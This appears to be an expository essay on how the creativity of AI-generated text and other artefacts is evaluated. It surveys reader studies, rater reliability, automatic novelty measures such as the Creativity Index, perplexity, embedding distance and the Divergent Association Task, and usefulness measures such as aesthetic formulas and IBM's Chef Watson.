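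When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written. The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values above 1 mean a preference for AI. The general readers preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.41 for the trained readers and 0.08 for the general ones. Two general readers looking at the same pair were therefore only slightly more likely to agree than by chance, although as a group they leaned clearly towards AI.

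The trained readers may have rewarded a style they had learned in the same programmes as the human writers. But their preference reversed after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The trained readers then preferred the AI passages for quality in an estimated 58% of comparisons, and the general readers did so in 70%. Part of the trained readers' earlier dislike came from clichés, which fine-tuning reduced. The general readers did not mark passages down for being recognisably AI-written, with or without fine-tuning.

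Dataconomy's *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets* (2024) reports an experiment in which people often rated unlabelled AI poems above poems by famous authors. Brian Porter, one of the researchers, thinks the average reader prefers poems that are easier to understand. Some participants took the difficulty of the famous poems as a sign that a machine had written them. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) groups readers by the features of a text that predict their ratings. One of its two main groups, largely lay readers, gives most weight to readability and to rich vocabulary and sentences. Differences between such groups could explain why published comparisons of human and AI stories contradict each other, since each result depends partly on which readers the researchers recruited.

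### The effect of an author's name

Readers also respond to information outside the text. In the experiment reported in *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, each participant read and rated one short story by a human author or by ChatGPT. Each story came with a label naming its author, which was false about half the time. Several news outlets reported in August 2026 that the experiment had 1,682 participants, while an earlier preprint gives the number as 1,498.

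Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written a story added about 3%. The highest ratings therefore went to AI stories with a false human label. In two further studies without labels, 905 participants in total did no better than chance at identifying the AI stories. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but knowledge of fiction did not help.

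The figures are less general than the large number of readers makes them look. The experiment used only three human stories and three by ChatGPT, according to Darth Sahara's Russian news report *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026). Different stories might have reversed the result, however many people read them. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 100 stories by students and 100 by ChatGPT, written from the same prompts. Their 380 readers found the two kinds equally novel but felt less drawn into the AI stories.

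The evidence for the label effect is stronger, because it comes from comparing ratings of the same text and several groups have found the effect. Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu swapped the labels on stories by a person and by ChatGPT, and readers gave lower ratings to the stories they believed a machine had written (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*). Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports on a later series of experiments in which this bias was very hard to remove.

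Readers' behavior may differ from their ratings. BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?*, a summary by the researchers, describes a test in which more than 650 people read a story that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the author Jason Brown. Only half of them knew it was AI-written. People said they preferred human stories, yet most were willing to spend as much time and money on the story when they knew a machine had written it.

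Colton's art-lover, who chose between two similar dot paintings based on their origins, behaved much like these raters. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) notes that literary scholars have long held that a text's meaning depends partly on who readers think wrote it. Blind ratings, which readers give without knowing the author, are the right measure for comparing two programs' prose, but they poorly predict how readers will receive a book with "written by AI" on the cover.

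### Asking for creative ideas and rejecting them

People's reaction to novelty can also depend on their state of mind. In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo investigated why organisations that ask for creative ideas so often reject them. In one experiment, they made some participants feel uncertain by telling them that a lottery would decide whether they received extra pay. Everyone then took a timed word-sorting test that compares how readily people link creativity and practicality with pleasant or unpleasant words. The uncertain participants still said they valued creativity, but on the test they linked creativity with unpleasant words more readily than they linked practicality with them.

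In a second experiment, participants judged an idea for a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to keep the foot cool. The researchers had put some of them in a mood to avoid uncertainty. These participants showed the same hidden bias, which made them less likely to recognise the shoe as creative.

A single invented shoe is weak evidence for how people judge ideas in general, and timed word tests measure attitudes only indirectly. But if the effect is real, it is a serious problem for a score built from ratings. An untried idea is nearly always more uncertain than a familiar one, so raters may mark it down for being new before considering whether it would work. Their usefulness ratings would then include a hidden penalty for novelty, and a program trained to match those ratings would learn it too.

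### How researchers usually ask people

Most evaluations of creative text programs take few precautions against any of this. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) reviewed 23 papers from two 2020 conferences, one on computational creativity and one on natural language generation (NLG). The programs wrote texts such as puns, rap lyrics, six-word stories and poems. The most common evaluation method was a questionnaire with a five-point scale. Researchers most often asked about meaning, grammar, novelty, relevance and emotional effect, though they used many different names for these.

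Most of the papers gave no reason for choosing their criteria. Two of them reused questions from a 2012 study of generated poetry, which had given no reason either. Many of the papers did not print their questions, and none reported testing the questionnaire first or described who the raters were. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar ask what an average of 3.5 for "coherence" can mean if some raters thought the word referred to grammar and others thought it referred to whether the plot made sense.

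People's judgments of creative work can depend heavily on how they are asked. In one reviewed paper, Hämäläinen and colleagues had a program turn ten standard Finnish poems into dialect. When people rated the poems on a five-point scale, the standard versions did better on every criterion. When people saw both versions side by side and chose which one they associated with a given word, they more often picked the dialect version for "originality", "creativity" and "poem-likeness". A developer would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which test they ran. The researchers suggest that raters scored dialect lower on the scale partly because it was unfamiliar.

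Panels are also small. Three to five raters per text is typical, and most are not experts. A standard formula from test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives an idea of what such a panel can measure. If *r* is the typical agreement between two raters, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of the same size. Taking the 0.08 that Chakrabarty and colleagues found among general readers as *r*, three raters give a reliability of 0.24 / 1.16, or about 0.21. Three trained readers, with *r* at 0.41, give about 0.68, which would take roughly 24 general readers to match. This is only a rough guide, because both passages in each pair were competent, and people would surely agree more when comparing a sonnet with a string of random words. But developers comparing two good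 programs are in the same position as those readers, so a panel of three general readers will tell them very little.

Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. When researchers repeated the test of JAPE's riddles with college students, the students agreed poorly overall, and least on how funny the riddles were.

### Mistaken judges or different audiences

One response is that lay judges are bad at rating creativity and should be replaced by experts, who do it well. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Lamb and colleagues lean toward this view, saying that non-experts cannot properly evaluate creativity even with a checklist. Trained readers notice allusions and clichés that others miss, and they agree with one another far more. But Hämäläinen and Alnajjar cite a 2017 poetry study, also by Lamb's group, in which using experts made no difference.

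The other response is that value depends on the audience, so the crowd and the editors were answering different questions. Lamb and colleagues also come close to this position, writing that creativity without "creativity to whom" is "operationally meaningless". *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 131 lay judges alongside its 28 experts because expert writers are not always typical of the people who buy books. *Expertise in Evaluating Choreographic Creativity* (Clements, Redding and colleagues, 2018) points out that experts decide dance auditions and competitions, but performers' livelihoods also depend on untrained audiences.

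An experiment that Lamb and colleagues did not try could help separate the two views. Crowd workers could read the discussion guide to *Poetry Magazine* and then rate the poems again. If they now preferred the professional poems, their earlier ratings would have reflected missing information and could fairly be called mistaken. If they understood the poems and still preferred the novices' work, the difference would be one of taste.

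Until somebody does, it makes sense to treat novelty and value differently. A person can be wrong about novelty, because one earlier example disproves it. Expertise helps here because experts know more of the reference set. Someone's judgment of value is harder to correct. An expert can point out what a reader has missed in a poem, but if the reader sees it and is still bored, the poem hasn't worked for that reader.

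A specification of value has to name its audience, which should be fairly narrow. "College-educated general readers" agreed so little that their average rating describes hardly any of them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), which proposes a method for evaluating very short fiction in Spanish, recommends combining expert critics with general readers. That is sensible as long as the two sets of ratings stay separate, since averaging them would hide any disagreement between the groups. JAPE's makers had an easier choice because their riddles were written for children, who were the obvious judges.

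## Measuring novelty automatically

Novelty is easier to measure automatically than usefulness, the other half of the standard definition, because a computer can search far more text for earlier examples of an idea than any expert has read. But the program must have a rule for how similar an earlier example has to be to count, a question Ritchie left open. Researchers have tried comparing texts by their words, by how predictable those words are, by the meaning of the whole text, and by its effect on someone's beliefs.

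### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The simplest measure of a text's novelty is the share of its n-grams that appear nowhere in the reference set. The choice of *n* matters a great deal, since almost every pair of words has appeared somewhere and almost no run of twenty has. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, avoided choosing a single length. Their Creativity Index starts from a quantity called L-uniqueness:

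*uniq*(*x*, *L*) = the share of words in text *x* that belong to no run of *L* or more words found in the reference set

The index adds up this share over a range of lengths:

Creativity Index(*x*) = *uniq*(*x*, *L*) + *uniq*(*x*, *L* + 1) + *uniq*(*x*, *L* + 2) + …

The text "The brick held three candles through the night" has eight words. If the reference set contains "three candles" and "through the night" but no other part of the sentence, matches of at least two words cover five of the eight words, which leaves 3/8 unique. At a minimum length of three, only "through the night" matches, which leaves 5/8 unique. At four, nothing matches, so the whole text is unique. The other rows of the table show what happens when the reference set grows.

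| Reference set | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three candles" and "through the night" | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 2.00 |
| the same, plus "held three candles through the night" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| the same, plus the whole sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues ran into the last case with famous books. Copies of these are widespread on the web, so Hemingway's writing would have scored zero. To avoid this, they removed every document that copied, quoted or cited the human text they were scoring.

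The reference set was RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. Professional authors and famous speakers scored on average 66.2% higher against it than language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

GPT-4 was harder to assess because it was trained on private data and on web pages up to two years newer than anything in RedPajama, so phrases it had copied could have looked original. The researchers instead built a reference set by having three other language models continue 150,000 sentences. Against this set, human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. But language models tend to write like one another, so this comparison mostly measures how much GPT-4 resembles other models rather than how much it copies from people.

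The Creativity Index also rewards new wording as if it were a new idea. In an experiment reported in *GENIE* (2026), a language model paraphrased 100 machine-written stories without changing their content. Paraphrasing raised the index with an effect size (the change relative to the spread of the scores) of 1.29, while giving the stories a new plot raised it by only 0.93. Paraphrasing had this effect even though the experiment used a version of the index that also counts close paraphrases as matches.

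### Perplexity and the judgment of professional writers

Perplexity measures how hard the words of a text are to predict. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, calculated it by counting. For each word, they found the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the reference set, and counted how often the word comes next:

*P*(word) = count(preceding words + word) / count(preceding words)

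If "her crooked candle" never occurs, but "crooked candle" occurs eight times and "burned" follows it twice, the probability of "burned" is 2/8. In a collection of ghost stories where "burned" always follows "crooked candle", it would be 1. The perplexity of an expression with *N* words is

(*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*

Four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64 have a perplexity of 8, as if a reader had to guess each word from eight equally likely ones. If every probability were 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) uses a related measure, surprisal (−log *P*), to measure originality. The probabilities come from a language model instead of counts, so the model's own predictions serve as the reference set.

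Saakyan's group tested whether high perplexity is a sign of creativity. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and had two language models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write passages from summaries of them. Both models' complete training data is public, so the researchers could count n-grams in it.

They then recruited 26 professional writers, who read the passages closely without rating them as a whole. The software highlighted about half the expressions in each passage, and the writers judged whether each one made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Three writers read each passage in the main study. The main study and a small follow-up on two commercial models produced 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions.

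The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in log perplexity (odds ratio 1.96). Yet writers judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91% of the time. Both results can hold because creative expressions are rare, and doubling the odds of something that happens 5% of the time raises its probability to only about 9%. Across the whole study, writers marked about 7% of expressions as novel, so a program that picked the most novel quarter would do little better than one that picked at random.

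Part of the 91% comes from disagreement among the writers. Of these expressions, 21% were judged creative by at least one writer. Each expression received just under three judgments on average, so that share would have been 9% if the writers had always agreed and about 26% if no two had ever chosen the same expression. The actual share is closer to 26%, which means that when one professional writer found an expression creative, the others mostly did not.

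Perplexity also missed good writing made of ordinary words. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its vividness and foreshadowing. By contrast, GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had a perplexity more than two standard deviations above average but did not fit its context.

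This kind of failure was more common in machine text. The researchers set aside expressions that made no sense on their own and checked whether the rest suited the passage. In the human passages, perplexity made no difference to whether an expression fit. In OLMo's text, the odds of fitting fell by about 16% for each standard deviation increase in perplexity, and in text by the larger and newer OLMo-2 they fell by about 38%. A likely reason is that the human authors and their editors had already cut the strange phrases that didn't work, while the models' first drafts were used unedited. If so, a score that uses perplexity is least reliable on unfiltered machine output, which is what developers most often want to score.

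The follow-up used only five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two leading models of 2025. The odds of being judged creative were about half as high for their expressions as for human ones. Higher perplexity again seemed to go with poorer fit, but the effect was not significant in this small sample.

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for better predictors of creativity. A detector's estimate of how machine-like a passage sounded did not predict it, but a model trained on experts' edits of AI writing did modestly. Given some examples, GPT-5 was moderately good at finding expressions that writers considered novel. It scored 41 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while random selection scored about 10. It scored only 13.5 at finding expressions that did not fit their context.

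On a separate set of passages, GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did (odds ratios of 1.88 and 1.66), and adding the index to GPT-5's counts did not improve the prediction. The counts only marginally predicted the preferences of an online crowd, among whom passages with more ill-fitting expressions were less popular.

### Embedding distance

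Embeddings offer a way around the paraphrase problem, because texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers whatever words they use. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a text *y* as its distance from the nearest text *d* in the reference set *C*:

novelty(*y*) = min over *d* in *C* of [1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))]

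Here φ is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a new text has the embedding (3, 4) and the reference set contains texts at (4, 3) and (0, 1), the cosines are 0.96 and 0.8, so the distances are 0.04 and 0.2. The novelty is the smaller distance, 0.04. Without the text at (4, 3), the novelty would be 0.2.

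Other researchers use the average distance, which is 0.12 here. The average is useful for judging whether a story differs from what most people write. It is a poor test for copying, because a story can be far from most of the reference set and still duplicate one obscure text in it.

Davydov and colleagues applied their measure to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data. They found that raw similarity also varied with a text's length and subject, even for human texts outside the training data, so they divided each score by the median for comparable human text. A result of 1 means that a text is as close to the training data as human writing is, and a lower result means more novelty.

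By this measure, instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests) made models more novel. Lu's group had found that training on human preferences had the opposite effect, lowering the Creativity Index by 30.1%, or by 8.9% when near matches also counted. The two studies used different models and tasks, but some of the conflict may come from the text they used for comparison. Davydov's group compared the models' answers only with text from the first stage of training, leaving out the examples used for instruction tuning.

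When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Chatbots constantly give replies like this, yet it scored 0.52, or about half as close to the training data as the human baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model can look novel when it repeats what it learned in tuning. If the reference set had included the tuning examples, the same reply would probably have scored as thoroughly unoriginal.

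They also report 83% agreement between their measure and human intuition, which seems to conflict with the results from professional writers. But only one person did the labelling, choosing the more novel or creative answer in each of 149 pairs. Each pair contained correct answers to the same question from the original and tuned versions of one model. The researchers used these two versions because their measure predicted a large difference between them. In their published examples, the tuned model's answers are often longer and more detailed, so a labeller who favoured such answers might have agreed with the measure nearly as often. The test shows that embedding distance can separate two very different styles of answer, but it is weak evidence that the measure could rank two competent stories.

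Nonsense is also far from everything in a reference set, so Davydov's group counted only correct answers wherever a benchmark supplied them. For free text, they read 50 samples from each of four models and removed the incoherent ones, which made up as much as 16% of a model's output. The main trends didn't change. The measure was more sensitive to the choice of human texts used for calibration. Two of the tuned models swapped places in the ranking when the researchers used a different set of approved answers.

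Embedding distance depends less on wording than the Creativity Index does, but it can miss changes in content. In the paraphrasing experiment in *GENIE*, a new plot had an effect size of only 0.22 on average embedding distance, compared with 0.45 for a paraphrase. Even so, a statistical test classed the paraphrased stories as equivalent to the originals. A single number for a whole story evidently reflects both its events and its style.

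### Bayesian surprise

A text can also be new in the sense that it changes what somebody believes. Bayesian surprise measures the size of this change. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 definitions of surprise and write this one as a relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Bayesian surprise = Σ *p*(*h*) log [*p*(*h*) / *q*(*h*)]

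The sum runs over the hypotheses *h* that the person considers. For each hypothesis, *p* is its probability before the person sees the artefact and *q* is its probability afterwards. The result is zero if the probabilities don't change.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a certain poet mostly writes rhyming verse, with nine poems in ten rhyming. The alternative is that the poet mostly writes free verse and only one poem in ten rhymes. The reader then sees an unrhymed poem. By Bayes' rule, the first hypothesis drops from 90% to 50%, and the Bayesian surprise is

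0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A second reader thought there was only a 10% chance that the poet mostly rhymes. The same poem lowers this to about 1%, for a surprise of 0.18 bits. This measure uses the reader's earlier beliefs in place of the reference set, so the score changes with the reader.

Surprisal, which Modirshanechi and colleagues call Shannon surprise, depends only on how improbable an observation was. A particular string of twenty random letters has a surprisal of 94 bits. But if the reader already knows that the letters are random, one more string doesn't change their beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise seems a better match for Boden's third kind of surprise, in which an idea shows that something apparently impossible can be done.

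It still does not exclude nonsense, because a first page of gibberish from a respected novelist would greatly change readers' beliefs about that novelist. The formula also needs a list of hypotheses with probabilities, which is easy to write down for a coin or a rhyme scheme but not for everything a reader believes about fiction. Researchers have nevertheless used it widely to measure originality, and Lav Varshney proved in 2019 that an artefact can score only so high on it while also meeting a standard of quality, as Franceschelli and Musolesi note.

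### The Divergent Association Task

A different approach is to test the generator instead of its artefacts. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced for people in 2021, a participant names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score is the average embedding distance between pairs of words, usually from the first seven valid answers:

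DAT = 100 × average of [1 − cos(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*)] over all pairs of words

Three words with pairwise distances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would score 80. The scoring compares each word only with the others on the list, so it uses no outside reference set.

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) is quick and needs no human raters, but the evidence that it measures creativity is indirect even in people. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, report that DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternate Uses Task. Alternate Uses scores correlate at only about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievements.

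A more basic objection to giving programs the Divergent Association Task (DAT) is that they can score highly by choosing words at random or by embedding distance. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no family of language models they tested scored higher than these random nouns. Most models also did better when told to maximise their DAT score than when given the normal instructions. Schapiro's group wrote a simple program that uses embedding distances to choose its words, and it scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

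Nakajima and colleagues responded with a conditional version, the CDAT, which supplies a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", one model's answers included "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation". The researchers measure appropriateness by how close the words are to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × average of [1 + cos(cue, *wᵢ*)]

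A model is disqualified if its average appropriateness is not significantly higher than that of random nouns. The remaining models are ranked by the same novelty formula as before.

The gate excludes random lists, as Nakajima's group intended, but it is low enough that every model passed at every setting, so it did not affect their ranking. It also tests a model's average, so a few irrelevant words can still raise the novelty score. Smaller models generally ranked higher because their words were further apart, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. Whether that makes the smaller models more creative depends on how much loss of relevance a gain in novelty justifies, and the gate resolves this only when relevance is very low.

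Schapiro and colleagues tested whether such scores predict anything about the work models produce. They gave the DAT, the CDAT and two other word tests to 55 language models and compared the results with the models' scores on seven benchmarks of creative writing, variety of output, combining ideas, and scientific ideas. They also controlled for general ability, measured by a broad knowledge and reasoning test, since a capable model may do well on everything.

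The ordinary DAT was the best predictor of creative writing. It correlated with three writing benchmarks at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61, and all three correlations remained significant after controlling for general ability. This was not true of any other test, including the CDAT, so requiring relevance as well as novelty did not make the test a better predictor of writing. User votes determine the scores on one benchmark and language models score the other two, so the correlations show agreement with those judges and not necessarily with experts.

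DAT scores can predict how well models write, even though random nouns outscore every model on the test. The correlation comes from models that were all responding to the test's instructions, and among them a high score may reflect a wide knowledge of words and how they relate. A program that picks nouns at random scores high without that knowledge, and nobody would expect it to write a good story. Training a model to raise its DAT score could also break the correlation, by raising the score without improving the writing.

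None of the tests predicted how varied a model's output would be. The DAT's correlations with two benchmarks of variety were 0.30 and 0.06, neither significant. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score, but it included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. In five models, the average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4 after instruction tuning, while the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The DAT scores each list separately, so it cannot detect that a model's lists have become more alike.

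### Comparing stories feature by feature

All these measures give one number, which makes it hard to tell whether a story has an unusual plot or merely unusual adjectives. The method in *GENIE*, published in June 2026, gives a separate novelty score for each of six features of a story: its characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. A language model writes questions about the stories that a given prompt might produce, about 17 per prompt, and assigns each question to one feature. Another model answers the questions for every story and rates how much the answers differ. For a story *t*, a question *q* and a reference population *D*, the score is

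novelty(*t*, *q*) = average over stories *d* in *D* of dissimilarity(answer for *t*, answer for *d*)

A feature's score is the average over its questions. If three of four reference stories take place on a rocky coast and one on a ship, a coastal story might get a setting score of 0.25, and a story set on the moon might get 1. If all four reference stories were set on the moon, the moon story would score 0.

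To test the method, the researchers had a language model change one feature of a story at a time. A new perspective raised the average perspective score from 0.37 to 0.80, and a new setting raised the setting score from 0.61 to 0.75. Paraphrasing had almost no effect, a clear improvement on the Creativity Index. However, rewriting a story's plot or perspective often altered other features too, and changes to characters or style did not have their largest effect on the corresponding scores.

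The method also takes far more computation than a word count, and its quality depends on the language models that generate the questions and answers and compare the answers. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on how similar pairs of answers were, with a score of 0.59 out of 1. The human checks covered the separate steps, but nobody asked readers whether the high-scoring stories seemed novel. So far the tests have covered only stories.

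The researchers built their reference population from 3,404 stories by 21 language models, and they warn against comparing dissimilar stories. One prompting technique seemed to produce the most novel stories, but these averaged 98 words, while those in the population averaged nearly 500. Very short stories differ from long ones in many ways unrelated to originality.

*GENIE* deliberately leaves quality out of the score, apart from a filter that first removes incoherent stories. In one edited story, canned goods narrate as "we", and the method can give full credit for this new perspective. However, a model trained on readers' preferences scored the edited stories lower than the originals on average, and the researchers themselves found some of the changes forced.

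## Measuring usefulness

A program can measure the novelty of a soup or a sonnet in much the same way, by comparing it with earlier examples, but measures of usefulness don't transfer between domains like this. Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, call novelty the more general concept and say that measures of quality are specific to the application.

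Even within one application, usefulness depends on purpose. Brown (2009), in *Computational Artistic Creativity and its Evaluation*, repeats a textile specialist's example of a bra made of barbed wire and plumbing fixtures. It would be terrible clothing, but its maker meant it as art. Brown also tried to use a well-tested product questionnaire on works of art, and found that much of it didn't fit. The questionnaire rates products on whether they are useful, understandable and logical, but art may break the rules on purpose and rarely comes with an explanation.

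Judgments also depend on who is looking and when. Brown points out that someone who sees an Impressionist painting for the first time today judges it differently from someone who saw it when it was new. A program can track changes in novelty by adding new works to the reference set, but there is no similar record of how taste has changed.

Ritchie left this problem to the people who use his criteria. Jordanous, Allington and Dueck (2014), in *Using online networks to analyse the value of electronic music*, quote him as being "deliberately general and unconstrained" about where value ratings come from. They find this understandable, because a standard that suits one domain may not suit another. They think a judge must know the domain well or have access to people who do. But collecting ratings from people is slow, and researchers often do it only at the end of a project, too late for the program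 to learn from the ratings. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that need fewer human judges or give the judges better evidence.

### Formulas for beauty

The simplest approach is to calculate value from the artefact itself. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that beauty is order divided by complexity:

*M* = *O* / *C*

The psychologist Hans Eysenck concluded from a series of experiments that people's liking increases with complexity. According to *On the mathematics of beauty* (2017), he proposed multiplying order by complexity (*M* = *O* × *C*) instead of dividing order by complexity as Birkhoff did. Suppose one tile pattern has an order of 4 and a complexity of 2, and another has 6 for both. Birkhoff's formula gives them 2 and 1, while Eysenck's gives them 8 and 36. The formulas rank the patterns in opposite orders, even though both use the same two measurements.

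Programs that evolve images need such a formula unless a person picks the parents of each generation, as in Karl Sims's system. Den Heijer and Eiben (2010), in *Comparing Aesthetic Measures for Evolutionary Art*, compared four:

- Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso, who built NEvAr, divide an image's visual complexity by the difficulty of processing it. They estimate both from how well different compression methods work on the image. The best images by this measure look complex but have a simple underlying structure.
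- Brian Ross and William Ralph's measure checks whether the changes of colour across an image follow a bell curve, as they do in many paintings.
- The fractal measure depends on fractal dimension, which describes how much fine detail a pattern has at different scales. In an earlier study, people shown fractal images tended to prefer a dimension of about 1.35, so the measure is highest there. Den Heijer and Eiben say that it is zero outside the range from 1.1 to 1.6.
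- The combined measure is the average of the other three.

For each measure, the researchers ran their program ten times, each time for ten generations of 200 images. They kept the five best images from each run, or 50 per measure, and then scored every set with all four measures.

| Images evolved under | Machado–Cardoso score | Ross–Ralph score | Fractal score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
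| Machado–Cardoso | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Ross–Ralph | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Fractal | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Combined | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.081 |

The measures use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable. On each of the three separate measures, the images evolved under that measure had the highest average. On the fractal measure, all 150 images evolved under the other measures scored zero. Images evolved under the combined measure averaged only 0.081 on it, while those evolved under Ross and Ralph's measure averaged 0.199. Ross and Ralph's scores tend to be much larger than the other two, so they dominate the combined average.

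Each formula also led to a recognisable style. Machado and Cardoso's produced simple images that reminded the researchers of 1960s pop art, Ross and Ralph's produced abstract textures, and the fractal measure favoured well-known mathematical fractals. Den Heijer and Eiben suggest that a measure is more widely applicable if it also gives good scores to images evolved under other measures. However, this shows only that two formulas agree, and no panel of viewers rated the images. The fractal measure also assumes that people dislike pictures outside its range, which is doubtful even if they prefer a dimension of 1.35 when comparing fractals with one another.

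Formulas can do better on a narrower task. *Creative Discovery using QD Search* (2023) compared 14 measures with the preferences of a drawing program's designer, who ranked 255 of the program's images. The best measure was structural complexity, calculated by blurring an image, reducing it to three tones and measuring how far a compression program can shrink the result. It correlated with the designer's ranking at 0.72, so it accounted for about half of the variation. That could be good enough to discard the worst images before the designer looks at the rest. But the correlation reflects one person's taste in one program's drawings, and picking the best of 14 measures on the same images makes it look slightly stronger than it is. A model trained on many people's preferences is a more flexible formula, but it still has to infer value from the artefact.

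### Chef Watson and the smell of a recipe

Another approach is to model how people respond to things in a particular domain. Varshney, Pinel and colleagues (2013), in *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity*, describe the IBM recipe program that became known as Chef Watson. It generates thousands or millions of combinations of ingredients and ranks them by Bayesian surprise, by how well the ingredients pair, and by how pleasant the dish should be. It predicts pleasantness in four steps:

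1. It starts with 70 odour compounds that people have rated for pleasantness.
2. A regression finds chemical properties that predict these ratings, such as the number of heavy atoms in a molecule.
3. The regression then predicts the pleasantness of compounds that nobody has rated.
4. The program looks up which compounds each ingredient contains and combines their predicted values into a score for the ingredient, and then for the dish.

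The designers had a good reason to score the parts of a dish separately. The program was meant to invent dishes unlike any existing recipe, and a model trained on ratings of whole recipes might be unreliable for them. People's responses to smells are also relatively easy to predict. *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, the study that supplied the 70 ratings, predicted how much people would like new odours about as accurately as another person's rating would, and its predictions held for both Israelis and Ethiopians. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* tested 909 people in 16 regions and found that people perceive odours in broadly similar ways.

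The step from compounds to dishes is weaker because it assumes that the pleasantness of a mixture is roughly a linear combination of the pleasantness of its parts. The supporting evidence comes from mixtures of two compounds, but one ingredient can contain hundreds. Under this assumption, an equal mixture of compounds that score 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.5. No dish could score higher than its most pleasant component, and fish sauce, which smells bad on its own, could only lower the score. But cooks use fish sauce because the combination tastes better than the separate ingredients.

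The pleasantness score also uses only smell, although Varshney and colleagues list the basic tastes, texture, temperature, colour, sound, memory and the room as influences on flavour. It is calculated from the ingredients, so a burnt quiche scores the same as a well-cooked one. It also ignores familiarity, which matters because the program is designed to suggest unfamiliar food. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* found that familiarity explained 13.5% of the variation in how pleasant people found odours, and that the strength of the link differed between cultures.

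The finished dishes provide little evidence about the program's pleasantness score. IBM's researchers report that people rated some of its recipes, including a Caymanian plantain dessert, as more creative than existing online recipes, but they give no figures. People also made the final choice, usually from the program's top ten suggestions. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Made Me A Kebab* describes a kebab of pork, apple and strawberry that was "surprisingly pleasant". The program chose the ingredients, but its cooking instructions were too vague to rely on, and a professional chef turned the list into a dish. Fortune (2015) quotes one reviewer who called the program's cookbook "confoundingly cohesive" and another who called it "algorithmically lousy". To test the pleasantness score, the researchers would have had to give people high-scoring and low-scoring dishes made with equal skill.

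### Code and proofs that pass a test

A machine can check directly whether some artefacts work. For example, a programmer can run a sorting program on a hundred lists and see whether each comes out in order. Passing doesn't prove that the program is correct, because it could have stored the hundred answers. Adding new lists makes this harder, but the tests still can't show whether another programmer could maintain the code or whether anybody needs it.

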